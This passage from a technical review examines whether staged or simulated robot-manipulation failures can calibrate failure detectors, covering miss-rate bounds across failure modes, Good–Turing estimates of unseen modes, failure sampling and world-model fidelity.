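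Petersen and colleagues applied a related filter to the simulated part of *FactoryNet*, dropping 5,138 faults that left no measurable trace. They note that this biases the dataset towards faults that are easier to detect. On the simulated UR3, all 1,250 runs in which the gripper let go of the object passed the checks, but only 439 of 1,250 runs with a motor control fault did. A failed task usually counts as a trace, so this filter probably matters less for detecting failed rollouts than for detecting hidden faults, although other checks could still remove failed runs.

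Researchers can test whether a detector is picking up traces of the intervention by including rollouts in which they intervened but the robot still succeeded. If the detector raises an alarm on 60% of those and on 5% of undisturbed successes, it is reacting largely to the intervention. This test is easy with interventions that don't alter the robot's commands or images, such as the cluttered tables that Rajaprakash and colleagues used, because the robot still succeeds in many of those rollouts. When researchers force the gripper open, there are rarely any successes to compare.

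### The comparison that is still missing

Of the studies here, only the surgical one compares natural and induced failures at the same fixed threshold. A brief literature search found no study that compares simulated and physical failures of the same kind this way, and none that uses failures from a robot's ordinary work.

Such a study would have to compare failures of the same kind. For example, it could compare misalignments that a policy makes by itself with misalignments that researchers cause by shifting the target, using the same physical robot and detector. It would also need many more failures than the ten natural ones on Huang and colleagues' physical robot. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 5% and 12% at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 245 natural failures and 245 staged ones. A laboratory could collect that many natural failures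 by using a policy that fails often, but the result might not carry over to a better policy whose remaining failures are subtler.

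## Whether staged failures cover the ways robots really fail

Even if each kind of staged failure is exactly as hard to detect as its natural counterpart, a calibration set can mislead by containing the kinds in the wrong proportions or leaving some out. Huang and colleagues, for example, induced no misalignments, although misalignments made up most of the natural failures that their surgical detector missed when using the wrist camera.

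The real miss rate M_P(t) is the sum, over all failure modes, of p_j, the mode's share of real failures, times m_j(t), the fraction of that mode's failures that the detector misses. The detector that Pacaud and colleagues trained shows how much the shares p_j can matter. Across its test sets, it missed 11% of imprecise grasps, 14% of failures in which the gripper never closed, 15% of those in which the robot handled the wrong object, and 39% of those in which the right object ended up in the wrong place or state. On a test set with equal numbers of all four, it would miss about 20% of failures. If 65% of a robot's real failures were of the last kind and the rest were split equally among the other three, it would miss 30%.

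A missing mode can do more damage. Suppose the staged modes make up 90% of real failures, and the detector misses 2% of those. The other 10% belong to a mode that nobody staged, and the detector misses 95% of them. The real miss rate is then

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 95% = 1.8% + 9.5% = 11.3%.

Tests on staged failures would show a 2% miss rate no matter how many the team ran. A 95% miss rate within one failure mode is plausible, since the surgical detector missed every grasp failure in one of its tasks when it used the fixed camera.

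### A bound that works for any mix

A team rarely knows the shares p_j, but it can do without most of them. Let u be the share of real failures that belong to unstaged modes. As with staged conditions, the miss rate over any mixture of staged modes can't exceed the rate for the worst of them. The detector can at most miss every unstaged failure, so

M_P(t) ≤ (1 − u) × (highest m_j(t) of any staged mode) + u.

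In the example, this gives 0.9 × 2% + 10% = 11.8%, compared with the true 11.3%. A simpler but looser version adds the worst staged miss rate to the unstaged share, which gives 12%.

A team can use the bound by applying the rank rule to each mode separately and taking the lowest resulting threshold. With five modes and a 5% target, this requires 19 staged failures per mode, or 95 in total. Ninety per mode, or 450 in total, are enough for 95% confidence that all five miss rates are below 5%.

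This approach causes more false alarms, because it uses the threshold for the hardest mode on all of them. The bound also depends on staged failures being faithful to real ones within each mode, and it can never fall below u, however many failures the team stages.

### Estimating the share of unstaged failures

The team can estimate u only from real failures. If it fixed its list of failure modes in advance, it can count the real failures that fall outside the list. Four out of 40 would give an estimate of 10%, with a 95% upper limit of about 21%.

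Often, though, the list comes from the failures themselves. Santhosh and colleagues, for example, generate new videos from the missed pickups, slips and drops that they have on record. No recorded failure can then fall outside the list, but the next one might. Good–Turing estimation, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, deals with this situation. It estimates the probability that the next failure belongs to an unseen mode as

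(number of modes seen exactly once) / (number of failures).

With 40 failures and four modes seen only once each, the estimate is 4/40, or 10%. This is the share of failures whose mode does not appear among the other 39 when each failure is set aside in turn. Only the four failures that are the sole examples of their mode meet that condition, so 10% of the failures would have been of a mode not seen before.

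The estimate is rough. If s modes appear once and d modes appear twice among n failures, its typical error is about √(s + 2d)/n. With s = 4, d = 3 and n = 40, that is 8 percentage points, so the true share could be close to zero or around 25%. The calculation requires the failures to be independent draws from ordinary use. If researchers set out to record ten examples of each kind, no mode appears only once and the estimate is zero, even if the robot can fail in other ways.

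The result also depends on how finely the team divides failures into modes. *TiPToP* (2026) describes a robot system with separate modules for recognising objects, modelling their shapes, choosing grasps and planning movements. It failed in 55 of 173 trials, and the researchers traced every failure to a module: 31 to grasping, 13 to errors in modelled shapes, six to object recognition and five to the planner. No module accounts for exactly one failure, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero. *BINDER* (2025) gives a finer breakdown for a mobile robot that fetches and places objects. It lists ten causes for 26 failures. Only one cause, a collision while placing an object, occurred exactly once, so the estimate is 1/26, or about 4%. Counting that collision with the three that happened during grasping lowers the estimate to zero. If every failure counts as its own mode, the estimate is 100%.

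Coarse modes make the unseen share u look small, but they make it harder to believe that staged and real failures within a mode are equally detectable. For example, "grasping failure" covers both a gripper that closes on air and one that holds a cup by its rim until it slips, and a detector may catch the first far more often. Fine modes make that assumption more credible but increase u, so the team can't tighten the bound just by relabelling its failures.

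A more reliable way to check u is to freeze the list and then collect more real failures. If the next 59 all belong to modes on the list, the team can be 95% confident that u is at most 5%. Those 59 failures could also certify the detector directly if it caught them all, but checking the modes is easier because it requires only a written record of what went wrong. Old maintenance logs may be enough, even if nobody saved the camera images that a detector would need.

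### How physical robots fail

*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) reports failures that Siemens engineers recorded on a factory floor in Erlangen, Germany. Their robot has to pick a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and push it into a gap in a cardboard package. The engineers fine-tuned π0.5, a policy that takes images and instructions as input, on 2,535 demonstrations. In each trial, the robot had to empty a bin of 30 bags, one bag per attempt. The engineers categorised the errors in every failed attempt from two of these trials.

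In a test of *ProgVLA*, another policy of this type, 32 attempts on a physical robot failed. *ProgVLA* (2026) reports that the most frequent cause was other objects obstructing the robot. In eight cases, the gripper closed firmly on an object and did not open before time ran out.

The table matches these failures with the four modes that Pacaud and colleagues stage by altering actions in simulation.

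| Observed failure | Share of failures | Closest simulated mode |
|---|---|---|
| Factory: bag contents left on top of the product | 65% | Wrong state or placement |
| Factory: several bags picked up at once | 23% | None |
| Factory: bag not fully inserted | 15% | Wrong state or placement |
| Factory: poor or failed grasp | 15% | Imprecise grasp |
| *ProgVLA*: obstruction by other objects | Over 25% | None |
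| *ProgVLA*: gripper does not open in time | 25% | None |

The factory percentages add up to more than 100% because some attempts contained several errors. They are consistent with 13 failures in each of the two trials, and such a small number makes them imprecise. For instance, incomplete insertion occurred in 23% of failures in one trial and 8% in the other, which would be three failures and one failure.

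The most common factory failure resembles the staged mode that Pacaud and colleagues' detector misses most often. In the *ProgVLA* trials, more than half of the failures have no counterpart among the four simulated modes. The simulated data include a gripper that fails to close, but not one that fails to open.

*Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) lists another kind of failure that is hard to stage by script. Small errors build up over a long task until the robot drifts off course, often after completing part of the task. Methods that alter a single step of a successful demonstration can't reproduce this drift. Longer tasks also bring new kinds of failure. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) sorts failures in simulated household tasks into ten categories, including stopping halfway and mixing up steps from two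 different tasks.

Pacaud and colleagues compared their staged failures with those of a learned policy. They ran the policy on 92 tasks, labelled three failures from each, and found a mix of failure modes similar to that in their staged data. This is useful evidence that their list of modes is sensible. But the policy ran in the same simulator they used for staging, so the comparison can't reveal modes that occur only on physical robots. Also, because they took three failures from every task, tasks the policy rarely fails count as much as tasks it fails constantly.

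Zhu and colleagues likewise write that the failed states in their own data may not match the distribution of actual failures. To teach the policy to recover from mistakes, an operator steered the robot into these states by remote control and then recorded the recovery. They suggest letting the policy fail by itself in future. They also found that many failures began with a poor camera view of the object. A detector that uses the same cameras would have the same poor view, but a failure staged in a well-lit, unobstructed scene would not reproduce this problem.

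All of these failures come from test sessions. The factory trials took place where the robot was meant to work, but the engineers still arranged the bins and ended each attempt after a minute. None of these studies shows how often robots fail over months of routine operation.

### Finding failures and sampling them

Researchers often use search algorithms to find failures. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) searches in simulation for small changes to an object's shape that make a policy fail badly. The researchers also tested some of these shapes on physical robots, in insertion and grasping tasks, and found that the failures carried over.

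A search like this can add failure modes to the list and so reduce u. But it doesn't show how often those modes occur, because the algorithm chooses the shapes for their effect on the robot. A thousand failures with specially deformed mugs would be a poor calibration set for a kitchen with ordinary ones.

Adaptive stress testing searches a simulation for the most likely path to failure. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed it to test aircraft collision avoidance systems. A learning algorithm chooses disturbances, such as sensor noise, and receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for choosing improbable disturbances.

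However, the most likely path may not belong to the most common failure mode. Suppose a robot can drop an object in one way, with a probability of 1%, and misplace it in 100 ways, each with a probability of 0.1%. The search returns the drop, although misplacements are ten times as common.

For calibration, a team would rather draw from the failure distribution, which is the distribution of ordinary rollouts that fail. The simplest method is to run the policy in ordinary simulated scenes and keep the failures. At the speed of Kim's simulations, a policy that fails once in 20 attempts would produce 59 failures in about half an hour, though a learned policy would probably run more slowly than Kim's scripted controller. These failures also include modes that nobody thought to script.

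When failures are very rare, this takes too long. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains a neural network to generate disturbances that lead to failure, in the same proportions as the simulator would. On five test problems, the network's samples matched the true failure distribution more closely than those of other methods. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) also treats the search for failures as a sampling problem, but looks for failures that are both likely and severe. That is sensible for deciding what to repair, but a calibration set drawn this way could contain too many severe failures, which may be easier to detect than mild ones.

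Samplers can also miss some kinds of failure entirely. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes a network that generates collisions between a self-driving car and another vehicle at a simulated junction. Because of an imbalance between scenarios, the network missed collisions with vehicles from some of the roads. The researchers fixed this by training a separate network for each scenario, but anyone who wants a natural mix of collisions then has to find out how often each scenario leads to one.

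### Errors that perfect sampling inherits

Even a perfect sampler reproduces only the simulator's failure distribution. Suppose that 1,000 real rollouts contain 50 drops and 50 misplacements, and the detector misses 30% of drops and 2% of misplacements. It then misses 16% of real failures overall. If the simulated gripper holds objects too firmly, 1,000 simulated rollouts might contain only ten drops but still 50 misplacements. The detector would then miss under 7% of simulated failures, even if each simulated drop were realistic.

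In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured errors of this kind in video-generating world models. They ran the same policies from the same starting scenes in a world model and in a reference environment, either a conventional simulator or a physical robot. People then labelled the stage of the task at which each failure occurred and whether it was a planning failure, such as going for the wrong object, or an execution failure, such as dropping the right one.

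The largest comparison used RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, with 20 tasks, five policies and 50 rollouts of each policy on each task. Across the seven world models, the average error in the frequencies of the two types of failure ranged from 16 to 34 percentage points. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the runs in the reference simulator, the frequencies differed by 6 points. These are frequencies among all rollouts, so part of the error comes from policies failing too often or too rarely in the world models.

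The mix of failures can also change. When one policy arranged blocks by size in the reference simulator, 75% of its failures occurred while it was grasping the small block and 18% while it was placing a block. In a world model called DreamDojo, the shares were 8% and 61%. (These figures exclude failures without a clear stage.) A calibration set from DreamDojo would therefore consist mostly of placement failures, even though the policy failed mostly at grasping in the reference simulator.

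Comparing success rates might not reveal such errors. The world model that best reproduced the differences in success rate between policies had a correlation of 0.60 with the reference on that measure, but only 0.05 on how often failures occurred at each stage.

The world models also tended to understate how much a change in the scene affects the robot. Zhang and colleagues chose 60 pairs of similar scenes where a policy succeeded much more often in one scene than in the other. In 95% of the comparisons, the difference was smaller in the world model. When they turned a bottle from 60 to 80 degrees away from its usual direction, one policy's success rate fell from 100% to 0% in the reference simulator. Only two of the seven world models showed any drop, and in both it was 20 percentage points. A team that sampled failures from such a model would get too few from the conditions where the robot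 fails most often.

The reference in these comparisons was itself a simulator, with its own errors. The study also includes 400 rollouts on a physical humanoid robot that swept up rubbish and collected clothes. The average error in the frequencies of planning and execution failures ranged from 9 to 24 percentage points across six world models. The researchers did not repeat the physical rollouts, so some of this error may be due to chance.

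### Predictive red teaming

A team may want to know which conditions cause failures without first building a simulator or running the robot in each one. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, propose a method that uses edited photographs:

1. Take images from the start of ordinary attempts, and have an image-editing model change one thing, such as the colour of the table. A vision-language model picks the best of four versions or rejects them all.
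2. Feed the edited images to the policy and measure how far its internal features are from those for ordinary images.
3. Flag an image if this distance is above a threshold. The threshold is set so that the share of ordinary images flagged equals the policy's ordinary failure rate.
4. Use the share of edited images flagged as the predicted failure rate under the new condition.

They tested the method on two policies that grasped objects with a physical arm and succeeded about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions. In more than 500 trials, they changed the lighting or background, added distractions, had a person stand close to the table, or altered the table's height. The predicted success rates differed from the measured ones by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The rank correlations between predicted and measured success across the 12 conditions were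 0.8 and 0.7. Each condition had only about 20 trials, so the measured rates are uncertain too, and the researchers consider an error of 19 points roughly within the noise.

Some effects would have been hard to guess. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing nearby made little difference.

These predictions could help a team estimate what share of failures occurs under each condition. Each condition's share is proportional to how often it occurs multiplied by how often the robot fails under it. Suppose a robot works at the wrong table height 10% of the time and fails in 90% of those attempts, compared with 5% of the others. Two-thirds of its failures then occur at the wrong height. If the team predicts a failure rate of 71% at that height, which is 19 points too low, it would still estimate the share at 61%.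 An error of the same size distorts the estimate more for conditions that the policy handles well. If the robot actually fails in 5% of attempts at the wrong height and the team predicts 24%, its estimate of the share rises from 10% to 35%.

Majumdar and colleagues point out that the method can't detect changes that are invisible in the first image, such as a heavier object. It also produces no rollouts for a failure detector to score.

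A later Google DeepMind system, described in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), does produce them. It starts from an edited image and uses a video model to generate an eight-second rollout in response to the policy's actions. The researchers compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on physical two-armed robots. For one policy, the correlation between predicted and real success rates across four kinds of change was 0.86. The generated videos also revealed a failure mode in which the policy, told to put an unfamiliar pink brush in a bowl, reached for a familiar banana instead.

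The researchers also looked for dangerous behaviour. In one generated video, the robot touched a person's hand as it reached for a block, and in another it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The researchers recreated both scenes with real props and observed the same behaviour. This confirms that the video model can generate real failure modes, but not that it generates them as often as they really occur.

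Predicted success rates were consistently lower than real ones, so some of the generated failures probably have no real counterpart. In some rollouts, objects appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. If such a rollout ends in failure, it adds a failure mode to the calibration set that no physical robot has. A detector trained on real images might flag it immediately, which would make the average miss rate on generated failures misleadingly low. The worst-mode bound is safer because an extra mode cannot lower the highest miss rate.
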